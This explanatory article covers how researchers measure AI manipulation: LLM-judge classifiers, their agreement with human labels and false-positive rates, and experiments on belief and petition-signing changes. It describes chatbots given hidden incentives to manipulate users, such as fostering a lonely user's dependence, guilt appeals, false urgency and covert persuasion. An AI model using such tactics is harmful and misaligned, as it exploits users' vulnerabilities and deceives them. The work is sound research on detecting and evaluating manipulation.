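# Measuring whether AI persuasion changes belief: manipulation classifiers and behavioural outcomes

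## What counts as manipulative language, and what counts as influence

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe or do. It can work through evidence and argument, or through guilt, fear or false urgency, which is what researchers and regulators usually mean by manipulation. They can measure manipulation in two ways. One is to use a manipulation classifier, which labels the system's text as manipulative or scores how manipulative it is. Most current classifiers are LLM judges, which are large language models that researchers prompt to label or score text. The other is to run an experiment in which people talk to the system, and check whether their beliefs or actions change compared with a control group. Two large studies in 2026 found that classifier results are a poor guide to whether people's beliefs or actions change.

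An example from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) shows how manipulative language and influence can differ. A user tells a chatbot that she feels alone and has no one to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can be the one place she comes to, since it knows she is really introverted. It has a hidden incentive, meaning a goal that the user does not know of, which is to make her depend on it.

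The reply contains no threat and no obvious lie. A reader who knows about the incentive and notices the use of the woman's personality will probably call the wording manipulative, but one who sees only the sentence may find it kind.

We can't tell from the text whether this user's belief moved. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, participants who brought up loneliness rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. If this user's rating had gone from 40 to 60, her signed belief shift would be +20, whatever a reader thought of the reply.

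### Rival definitions of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" in the broad sense of any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. In the narrow sense, the word means rational persuasion, or offering reasons that the other person can think about and evaluate. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion, by contrast, as constraining someone's choices until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants.

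The target of rational persuasion or coercion usually knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues build on this by defining manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A manipulator can do this by deceiving the target, which means planting a false belief, by framing true information so that it triggers a known bias, or by playing on a feeling of guilt without the target noticing.

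But people also call many quite open tactics manipulation. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle imagines Irving trying to change Tonya's mind after argument has failed. Irving might make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will scorn her, or threaten to sulk. He might also nag her, which she could hardly fail to notice.

Noggle sorts philosophers' accounts of manipulation into rough groups. One group, which includes the hidden influence view, holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. Trickery accounts hold that the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or excessive guilt. They fit Iago's treatment of Othello well but fit nagging poorly. Pressure accounts hold that the manipulator pressures the target to comply, though less strongly than a coercer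 would. They cover nagging but don't cover pure misdirection. Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, but then it is unclear why one word covers both. Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen, for example, treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, with no sharp boundary.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation without requiring it to be hidden. In one of his cases, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York openly tells her over and over that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator picks a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for going along.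 A manipulator can be careless in this sense while choosing words carefully for their effect.

Klenk's second objection is that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. A car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride would be manipulating an inattentive buyer but not an alert one, even though he did the same thing to both. Susser and colleagues can reply that they distinguish attempting to manipulate from succeeding, and that they call the attempted covertness central. They also suspect that most open guilt trips are failed attempts at covert ones. This reply covers the salesman but not Mike, who never tried to hide anything.

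Anyone who writes instructions for labelling text has to take a side in this dispute, knowingly or not. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues, meaning kinds of wording that a classifier searches for:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, or running down some group or person as alien
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
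- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Mike's remarks appeal to guilt, so they count as manipulative on this list. A labeller who followed Susser and colleagues strictly would not count them, since Janice knows what her father is doing. A labeller who used a trickery account would have to ask whether Janice's guilt is excessive, and by whose standard. Some trickery theorists use the influencer's own standard, under which the remarks would not be manipulative because Mike thinks her guilt is entirely appropriate. Others use an objective standard, under which the remarks might be manipulative.

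Most of these definitions need facts that a transcript does not contain. A hidden incentive is deliberately kept out of the conversation, and carelessness in Klenk's sense concerns how the speaker chose the words. It is also unclear whether a chatbot has intentions at all. Noggle sets out several possible replies: that manipulation needs no intent, that machines cannot manipulate because they lack it, that they manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the question is whether the designer took enough care.

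Cues avoid these problems because they are features of the wording, which makes labelling feasible. But a labeller who relies on cues alone may flag a frightening but accurate warning about smoking, and will miss a calm, one-sided recommendation of a product that earns the chatbot's operator a commission.

### Harm and its measurement

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong of trying to get round someone's reasoning, and it exists even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the attempt works, which requires that the person's belief or behaviour changes in a way that goes against their interests.

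Process harm is counted separately from outcome harm because manipulation can seem objectionable even when its outcome is good. In Noggle's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would not condemn Irving on balance, but many would still say that he should have found another way if there was one, a judgement that outcome harm cannot explain.

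Not everyone accepts that manipulation is wrong in itself. Cohen argues that it is not typically bad, since small non-rational influences help much of social life go smoothly. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation wrongs people only when it infringes some independent right. If either is correct, counting manipulative cues does not measure how often people are wronged.

Process harm and outcome harm each have a proxy measure. For process harm it is propensity, or how often a model produces manipulative cues under given conditions. Akbulut and colleagues divide the number of responses that contain at least one cue by the total number of responses, so a model with cues in 20 of 200 responses has a propensity of 10%. For outcome harm it is efficacy, or how much the model changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control condition. They call this *persuasive* efficacy. The adjective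 is important because high efficacy alone does not prove manipulation, since a person who changed her mind may have responded to a good argument rather than to a cue.

Propensity is easier to measure than efficacy because a developer can estimate it from the model's text before release, even from simulated conversations, while measuring efficacy requires human participants. If the two were correlated strongly enough, developers could measure propensity instead of efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues give this possibility as one reason to evaluate process harm before a model's release.

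### Four kinds of conversation

Whether wording is manipulative and whether a belief changes are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The table below illustrates them with a shop assistant trying to sell an extended warranty for a washing machine to a customer who thinks warranties are a waste of money.

| | Belief changes | Belief does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative wording** | The assistant falsely says that the offer ends in ten minutes. The customer now thinks the warranty is worth having. | The assistant falsely says that the offer ends in ten minutes. The customer has heard this line before and still thinks the warranty is a waste. |
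| **No manipulative wording** | The assistant calmly quotes accurate repair costs. The customer now thinks the warranty is worth having. | The assistant calmly quotes accurate repair costs. The customer still thinks the warranty is a waste. |

The top right cell contains process harm without outcome harm. A classifier correctly flags the lie in this case, but it would be wrong to infer from the flag that the lie influenced anyone.

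The bottom left cell is more awkward because it mixes two very different situations. The assistant may have told the customer everything that mattered, or he may earn a commission and have left out that the manufacturer's free guarantee covers the same faults. He could use exactly the same words in both cases, and a classifier given only those words would label them the same way.

A classifier can therefore replace an experiment only to the extent that real conversations fall in the top left and bottom right cells. Sorting conversations into cells is harder than the table suggests, and experiments compare groups because any single customer might have changed her mind anyway.

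### Three statistics

A **correlation coefficient** measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 (all points lie on a falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (all points lie on a rising line). The usual version, Pearson's *r*, is calculated by multiplying each case's differences from the two averages, averaging those products, and dividing by the product of the two standard deviations. Spearman's *ρ* is the same calculation done on ranks, and the point-biserial correlation is Pearson's *r* when one of the quantities is a yes or no.

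Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 100 conversations, and beliefs change in 30 of the flagged conversations and 20 of the unflagged ones. The correlation between flag and change is 0.2, so a straight-line prediction from the flag accounts for 0.2², or 4%, of the variation in belief change.

A high correlation does not rule out consistent error, because forecasts that are always 20 points too high can still correlate perfectly with people's actual beliefs. Correlation also does not establish cause. If stubborn users lead a chatbot to make more guilt appeals and also change their minds less, guilt appeals will correlate negatively with belief change even if they have no effect.

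The **odds ratio** is the odds of an event in one group divided by its odds in another. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the same example, beliefs changed in 60% of the flagged conversations and 40% of the others. The odds of a change are therefore 30 to 20, or 1.5, for flagged conversations and 20 to 30, or about 0.67, for the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. But a change was only 1.5 times as likely in flagged conversations. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities only when the event is rare. For probabilities of 2% and 1%, it is 2.02.

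Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Shen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.01 for participants whose chatbot had a harmful incentive, and describe them as twice as likely to shift toward the harmful belief. If 40% of the comparison group had shifted that way, the same odds ratio would mean about 57% in the harmful-incentive group, or 1.4 times as likely. Akbulut and colleagues also report their efficacy results as odds ratios, against a control group that read static information cards. A value of 1 means that the chatbot did as well as the cards, though people in both groups may have changed their minds.

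**Chance-corrected agreement.** Two people who label text will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Say that two labellers each flag 10 responses out of 100, and that only 5 of these are the same responses. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, which makes 90% raw agreement. But two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree 82% of the time. An agreement coefficient takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

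(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly but also handles rating scales and more than two labellers.

Raw agreement can also understate reliability. When Shen and colleagues had two trained annotators name the manipulation tactic in 98 chatbot turns, the annotators agreed on only 55.1% of them, but alpha was 0.47, slightly higher than in the invented case with 90% agreement. Annotators rarely match by chance when they have many tactics to choose from. An alpha of 0.47 still reflects a lot of disagreement, and such noise in the labels weakens any correlation between them and belief change, even where a real relation exists.

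## How manipulation classifiers work and how reliable their labels are

Researchers build manipulation classifiers from human labels like these, and they usually test them against more labels of the same kind. A typical project has five steps:

1. Researchers list the cues they want to find and define each one.
2. They collect texts that may contain the cues, such as film dialogue or chatbot conversations.
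3. People read the texts and mark the cues they see.
4. The researchers either train a small model to reproduce those labels or write a prompt for an LLM judge.
5. The classifier reads new text and returns a label or score for each reply, or for the whole conversation.

Suppose a chatbot with a hidden incentive to get a user to sign a petition writes, "Most parents on your street have signed, and the vote could come any day." A labeller using the eight cues of Akbulut and colleagues would have to consider at least two. Social conformity pressure means pushing a person to follow a group's norms, and the remark about other parents seems to fit. False urgency means pushing a person to act by stressing that time is short. The urgency isn't false if the vote really is next week, but the labeller can't tell that from the message. Appeals to fear raise the same difficulty, because the definition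 covers exaggerated or invented dangers.

In step four, training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible, which usually takes hundreds or thousands of labelled texts. An LLM judge needs few or none. Researchers put the definitions and the text into a prompt and ask which cues are present. The prompt is called few-shot if it includes labelled examples and zero-shot if it doesn't. Akbulut and colleagues use a few-shot judge.

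### Where the text comes from

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *MentalManip* from 617 film scripts because they wanted conversations written by people. Manipulation is rare in ordinary dialogue, even in films, so they searched for likely scenes with 175 key phrases and a small classifier, then had three students label each one. About 70% of the 4,000 dialogues they kept are manipulative by majority vote, a far higher share than in the scripts as a whole.

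Film lines also tend to be more dramatic than everyday speech, as *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) points out. That paper offers 5,000 dialogues from web videos as an alternative. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses reality-show transcripts, and CLAIM, another 2025 detector, uses courtroom transcripts. The manipulator is human in all of these sources.

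For chatbots, researchers have mostly relied on simulation. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write whole conversations, including the user's side. Most prompts named one of seven tactics, such as guilt-tripping, and asked the model to rate, from 1 to 10, how well its conversation represented the tactic. The rest asked the chatbot only to be persuasive or helpful. Annotators found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations with a named tactic, 75% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the helpful ones. A classifier trained on such data learns to recognise guilt-tripping as language models perform it when told to.

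In PersuSafety, the framework from *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one language model tries to persuade another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the transcript. The judge also receives the true situation, for example that an investment plan's projected returns are inflated. The GPT-4o judge in *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) likewise receives the facts that the chatbot was hiding.

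This supplies facts that a transcript leaves out, but it works only because the researchers wrote the scenarios. A company monitoring real conversations would often not have those facts. AI-LieDar also tests only for lying. If a chatbot frightened someone with selected truths, its response might be labelled a "partial lie" because of what it left out, but the label wouldn't record that it used fear.

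The tools differ in what they return as well.

| Tool | Text | Output |
|---|---|---|
| MentalManip, by Wang and colleagues | 4,000 film dialogues | Manipulative or not, plus the technique and the victim's vulnerability |
| ChatbotManip, by Contro and colleagues | 553 simulated conversations | Yes or no for manipulation in general and for each of seven tactics |
| PersuSafety, by Liu and colleagues | Simulated conversations from 572 persuasion tasks | 0, 1 or 2 for each of 15 unethical strategies, and a separate rating of effectiveness from 1 to 5 |
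| AI-LieDar, by Su and colleagues | 2,160 simulated conversations | Truthful, partial lie or falsification |
| CLAIM, as Shen and colleagues describe it | 1,063 courtroom transcripts | Manipulative or not |
| Judge of Akbulut and colleagues | Chatbot replies to real and simulated users | Yes or no for each of eight cues, reply by reply |

Some benchmarks apply similar labels to compare chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench (2025) as testing single replies for manipulative design patterns, such as sycophancy and tactics for retaining users. *CogManip* (2026) tests conversations of several turns.

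### How far people agree

Wang and colleagues measured agreement on whether a film dialogue was manipulative at all, and got a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.596. Contro and colleagues had three people rate each of 100 conversations on a seven-point scale, and got an alpha of 0.61 on the same general question. By a common rule of thumb, agreement is substantial above 0.60 and almost perfect above 0.80.

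Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative, but much less on which tactics it used. In ChatbotManip, alpha was 0.59 for peer pressure but only 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for negging (making people feel bad about themselves so that they comply).

Some of this drop may come from alpha itself, which corrects heavily for chance when nearly all the labels are the same. Contro and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this. For emotional blackmail, AC1 is 0.76 and alpha is 0.24. But guilt-tripping and gaslighting score below 0.4 on both measures, so people do seem to disagree about those.

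Labellers agree more when the questions are narrow. It's easier to see whether a chatbot ignored a goodbye, for example, than whether it made someone feel guilty. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) looked at how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Two raters used categories such as ignoring the user's intention to leave, and their agreement (alpha) was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every app.

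Human labellers also do better when they have the facts. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a study of conversations in which people manipulate information, two labellers received the full evidence behind each case and reached a kappa of 0.782 on a sample of 100. That kappa measures whether people can reproduce a label when they know what happened, not how well they would do with only the conversation, which is usually all that a classifier on a live chat service has.

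### How far classifiers agree with people

Four measures come up repeatedly in tests of classifiers:

- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, twice their product divided by their sum, and is high only when both are.

All four treat the human labels as the truth.

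Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best LLM judge on ChatbotManip, with an average F1 of 0.62. A much smaller model that Contro and colleagues trained on their own data got 0.61. Gemini was much better at detecting manipulation in general (F1 of 0.91) than emotional blackmail (0.46). The 0.91 is high partly because most of the dataset is manipulative, so a classifier that flagged everything would also be right most of the time.

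In MentalManip, GPT-4 Turbo, prompted without examples, had an accuracy of 0.657 on the dialogues to which all three students gave the same label. About 69% of those dialogues are manipulative, so always answering yes would have scored higher. Llama-2-13B nearly did that, flagging 879 of the 899 dialogues that the students considered harmless. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of the 899, and Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake profanity and general nastiness for manipulation. Developers have since replaced these models, but comparing any new classifier with always answering yes is still a useful check.

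A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers compare it with human labels. Liu and colleagues report that their judge was 92.6% accurate, after showing doctoral students its scores and asking them to confirm or correct each one. People who see an answer first are likely to accept it in borderline cases, so the figure is probably higher than independent labelling would have produced. Su and colleagues had three graduate students label 120 conversations themselves, then compared the judge's labels with the majority label. The judge matched the majority label 85% of the time, while all three students agreed in 73% of cases. This is a stronger test, but it concerns lying, and both the students and the judge knew the hidden facts.

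Agreement between two LLM judges is even weaker evidence that labels are correct, because the models may make the same mistakes. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, labels from Claude and GPT agreed at a kappa of 0.851, which was higher than the agreement between the two human annotators.

### Google DeepMind's check of its judge

Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly than most. They assembled 499 chatbot replies from 271 conversations, some synthetic and some from earlier studies with people. They collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, plus others from experts and their own team. Because these replies were about public policy, they applied the judge only to their public policy experiment, not to the ones on finance and health.

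The first test used clear examples of each cue being present or absent. Between two and five university professors who study manipulation and related subjects supplied the correct labels. The judge had an accuracy of 0.948, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938.

For the second test, the researchers took up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which gave them many borderline replies and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. The updated judge had a precision of 0.699 against their labels and an accuracy of 0.573, compared with about 0.5 for a coin flip.

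Akbulut and colleagues give no recall for the hard cases, but the other two figures imply that it was at most about 0.76, if both come from the same pooled labels. In that best case, the judge correctly flagged 57.3% of the replies. With a precision of 0.699, it also wrongly flagged 24.7% and missed the remaining 18%, so recall was 57.3 / (57.3 + 18). Any other split of the same figures gives a lower recall. This limit applies only to replies that the earlier judge had flagged, because the hard set left out any cues that judge had missed.

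Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to label a small number of the hard cases, to check whether the judge or the lay labellers were wrong about them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, between the experts and the lay labellers. The researchers conclude that the judge's labels reflect a more stable, if conservative, concept of the cues than lay people's do.

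There is little evidence for that. An alpha of 0.15 is better than −0.046, but it is still very low and comes from few examples. Any labeller would find it hard to get a high alpha on a set chosen for its difficulty, though. It would help to know how well the experts agreed with each other on the same replies, because a judge is unlikely to agree closely with experts who disagree among themselves.

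The two tests show that the judge can recognise a textbook guilt appeal or false deadline. Its performance on real conversations depends on how many of them resemble textbook examples, and neither test set was a random sample of what chatbots write.

### A classifier that its makers abandoned

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) worked on the design of a chat window that warns people about manipulation as it happens, and they considered using a classifier to trigger the warnings. They took their categories from Shen and colleagues' scheme, which has 17 manipulative tactics and five types of hidden incentive.

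In a pilot, two authors independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement with each other had a kappa between 0.352 and 0.486. An LLM classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, with a kappa of only 0.010 to 0.106. The authors' disagreement explains only part of the classifier's low agreement, since they still agreed with each other far more than the classifier agreed with either of them.

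They gave up on the classifier and instead had their chatbot plan which tactic to use, if any, before writing each reply. The interface showed that plan to the user. This is a sensible way to test warnings, but it requires control of the chatbot. Someone monitoring another company's product would have to rely on the text of the replies.

LLM judges have done better on a related task. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used one to label real conversations for 28 features, such as whether a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters at a kappa of 0.566, not far below the 0.613 among the raters themselves. However, many of these features may be easier to identify in text than manipulative tactics.

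### Why rare cues produce false flags

A classifier can look better on a test set with many positive examples than it would in use. DeepMind's clear-case figures can show how much better, because together they imply a false-positive rate, which is the share of replies without a cue that the judge still flags.

Let *p* be the share of test examples that contain the cue. The judge misses 6.2% of these, or 0.062*p*. It correctly flags 0.938*p*, and since 7.2% of its flags are wrong, its false flags come to 0.938*p* × 0.072 / 0.928, or about 0.073*p*. Misses and false flags together make up the 5.2% of labels that are wrong, so *p* is about 0.39. False flags are then 2.8% of all examples, and 61% of examples lack the cue, so the false-positive rate is 2.8 / 61, or about 4.6%.

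Suppose a developer runs this judge on 10,000 replies, of which 200 (2%) contain a particular cue. The judge correctly flags 188 of those 200 and wrongly flags 451 (4.6%) of the other 9,800. About 3 in 10 of its 639 flags are therefore correct, and the developer would report a propensity of 6.4% when the true figure is 2%.

The problem shrinks quickly as the cue becomes more common:

| Replies that contain the cue | Replies that the judge flags | Flags that are right |
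|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.4% | 29% |
| 20% | 22.4% | 84% |
| 60% | 58.1% | 97% |

The same judge could therefore be quite adequate for a chatbot under orders to manipulate, and poor for monitoring an ordinary assistant.

The 4.6% figure probably overstates the false-positive rate for ordinary replies. In synthetic conversations where the chatbot's only task was to help the user decide, Akbulut and colleagues' judge flagged 1.9% of replies for any of the eight cues, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 2%. But if 2% of replies contained a cue, a 2% false-positive rate would still make about half the flags wrong.

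Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they had GPT-4 search the film scripts for manipulation. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464, about a third, to be manipulative. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* reports a manual check of every message its judge flagged for two sensitive categories. The check confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Checking flags by hand removes false positives, but it can't recover anything the judge missed. Contro and colleagues expect false flags to be a serious problem in large-scale monitoring, and consider current detectors not yet good enough for it.

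More careful labelling and better judges could reduce all these errors, but the labels would still only show that labellers agree about a text. Nobody asked the labellers whether a reply had changed the recipient's mind, and the recipient was often a film character or a language model playing a user. When Shen and colleagues ran several of these tools' prompts on conversations with real people, the scores had little or no correlation with how much those people's beliefs changed.

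## How experiments measure changes in belief and behaviour

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments in the UK to measure changes in both beliefs and actions. A participant in the second one went through these steps:

1. She rated how much she supported a real petition, for example one to end the suffering of mother pigs, and the organisation behind it. This study used a seven-point scale, while many others use 0 to 100.
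2. A computer put her at random into the control group or into a group with one of eight persuasion strategies.
3. She had a text conversation with a chatbot, which took about seven minutes on average. The chatbot had instructions to persuade her to sign the petition without revealing that aim. If she was in the control group, it discussed something neutral instead, such as recycling.
4. She rated the petition and the organisation again.
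5. She decided whether to sign. To do so she had to go to a separate website, enter her name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation.
6. The researchers debriefed her, which means explaining afterwards what the study was for.

The fifth step measures a behavioural outcome, which is something a participant does rather than a belief she states. The researchers counted only people who completed every step on the website. Participants who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those in the control group.

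### What the control group is for

A participant's second rating can differ from her first even if the chatbot didn't influence her. She may have thought more about the subject or put the slider in a slightly different place. People who give unusually high or low first ratings also tend to give more moderate second ones, which is called regression to the mean. All of this happens in the control group too, so researchers take the difference between the two groups' averages as the effect of the chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including stubbornness.

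The difference between the persuaded group and the control group has to be interpreted in light of what the control group did. If the control group didn't talk to a chatbot, the difference includes any effect of having a conversation. Giving them a neutral chat removes that effect, but the persuaded group has still spent longer thinking about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, addressed this in a preliminary test by having everyone discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one.

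A one-sided leaflet also persuades people, so a chatbot's measured effect is much smaller when the leaflet is the control. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared reading a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o with talking to the same model. The conversation moved opinions by 2.9 points more than the message, or 41% more, so the message moved them by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. With only the message as a control, the study would have reported an effect of about 3 points instead of 10.

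None of these controls isolates the effect of manipulation. That would require a control group whose chatbot argued for the same conclusion, at similar length, without manipulative cues.

### Four ways to score a change

Suppose that five people talk to a chatbot that argues for a statement, and that 100 means complete agreement with it. Researchers could score the results in four ways:

| Rating before and after | Signed shift | Absolute shift | Strengthened? | Crossed the midpoint? |
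|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, then 60 | +20 | 20 | No | Yes |
| 48, then 52 | +4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 70, then 80 | +10 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 30, then 45 | +15 | 15 | No | No |
| 70, then 55 | −15 | 15 | No | No |
| All five | +6.8 on average | 12.8 on average | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Signed belief shift keeps the direction of each change, so a move away from the chatbot's position counts as negative. Absolute belief shift ignores direction, so it counts that move the same as an equal move toward the chatbot's position. Strengthening applies only to people who already leaned toward the chatbot's position and then moved further toward it. Crossing the midpoint is easy to explain to a general audience, but it counts a move from 48 to 52 the same as one from 40 to 60 and ignores a move from 30 to 45.

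The choice of score can change a study's conclusions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI responses that varied in detail and confidence. Participants gave their ratings on a slider from 0 to 100 that excluded 50, so everyone had to take a side. Very confident responses shifted people's ratings towards the AI's position but were less effective at getting people to switch sides, so counting only switches would have underestimated their effect.

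Wu and colleagues also had a category, called deviation, for people who moved away from the AI's position. Many of these participants had misunderstood which side the AI was on. Their ratings changed, and the AI's response may well have caused the change, but it would be odd to call this persuasion.

### Why absolute shift counts noise

Random error in ratings makes the average absolute shift greater than zero even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone, and each rating differs from the person's true belief by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The shift is the difference between two ratings, so it contains both errors, and its standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points. The average absolute shift, which ignores the sign of each shift, is √(2/π) times that, or 11.3 points. The average signed shift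 is zero because the errors cancel out.

If the chatbot does raise everyone's belief by 5 points, the average signed shift becomes 5, but the average absolute shift rises only from 11.3 to 12.0. A researcher who looked only at absolute shift would have trouble telling the two cases apart, because it is large in both.

Absolute shift is useful when a chatbot moves people in opposite directions. If half the participants move up by 20 points and the other half move down by 20, the average signed shift is zero, but the average absolute shift is about 21 points with the same rating errors. To interpret the absolute shift, researchers need to compare it with the 11.3 points that rating errors alone produce in a control group.

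Noise also affects midpoint crossings. With the same errors as before, someone whose real belief stays at 55 would give ratings on opposite sides of 50 about 43% of the time, compared with about 4% for someone who stays at 70. A study with many undecided participants will therefore record many changed minds whether or not the chatbot is persuasive.

### How reliable a rating is

Researchers can reduce the error by asking several questions about the same belief. If three questions each have an independent error of 10 points, their average has an error of 5.8, and the absolute shift due to noise falls from 11.3 to 6.5. The improvement is smaller if the errors have a common cause, such as a participant misunderstanding the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study used three questions per issue, while participants in Shen and colleagues' loneliness example rated a single statement.

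The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. Shifts calculated from quite reliable ratings can still be unreliable. Suppose people's real beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and ratings have an error of 10. The variance (the standard deviation squared) is then 625 for real beliefs and 100 for error, so the reliability of a single rating is 625 / 725, or 86%. But if the chatbot's real effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the shift has a real variance of 100 and an error variance of 200, because both ratings contribute error, so its reliability is only 100 / 300, or 33%.

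This limits how well anything can predict an individual's measured shift. In this example, even a perfect forecast of each person's true shift in belief would correlate at only √(1/3), or 0.58, with the measured shifts. With three independent questions, the limit would be 0.77. Noise in the ratings therefore partly explains a low correlation between a classifier's scores and belief shifts, but it can't by itself explain a correlation near zero.

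These errors affect comparisons between groups much less. With 1,000 people in each group and errors of the same size, the difference in average shift would have a margin of error of only about 1.2 points.

*Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* cites a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston which found that asking for a rating twice makes estimates significantly more precise. The paper also discusses concerns that the first rating may alert people to the topic or make them reluctant to contradict themselves.

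### Answers meant to please the researcher

People may also move the slider because they think the researchers want them to. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, describe a demand effect as the bias that arises when participants work out the purpose of a study and answer to help confirm its hypothesis. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of participants what the researchers expected to find. On average, this made no difference to the results. Even when they offered people money to give the expected answers, they found only occasional effects.

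A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays the suggestion that participants ignored the hint because they were ignoring most of the survey. If so, the result is less reassuring than it sounds, because there would be few demand effects but a lot of noise.

More recent work has also found that experimenter demand has small effects. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, put strong pressure on participants to try to produce false results, but never eliminated or reversed the effects they were testing. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

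Even so, a chatbot that argues for one side for ten minutes makes the purpose of a study more obvious than most surveys do. One check is whether people who give self-flattering answers elsewhere also show larger effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), an experiment in which participants followed political content creators, used official records to identify the 28% of participants who claimed to have voted but had not. The effects on their political positions were nearly identical to the effects on everyone else's. Another check is to ask participants to do something that requires money or effort.

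### From stated belief to action

People can say in a survey that they support a cause and still do nothing for it. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured both support and signing, so they could test whether the chatbots that changed beliefs most also produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

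Neither figure is precise. With only 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is even wider with eight points. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation to predict.

Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best of the eight strategies for raising support for the petition, but the worst for getting signatures. The chatbots raised support mostly among participants who did not already favour the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this was not only because supporters had little room left on the rating scale. A study that used only ratings would have missed much of the chatbots' effect on people who already agreed with them.

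The size of the effect also depends on the action. In the first experiment, the chatbots made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but raised donations by only 4.9% of the participants' bonus. Participants could also earn money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the chatbots increased this by 2.3 clicks. The effect on clicks was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.

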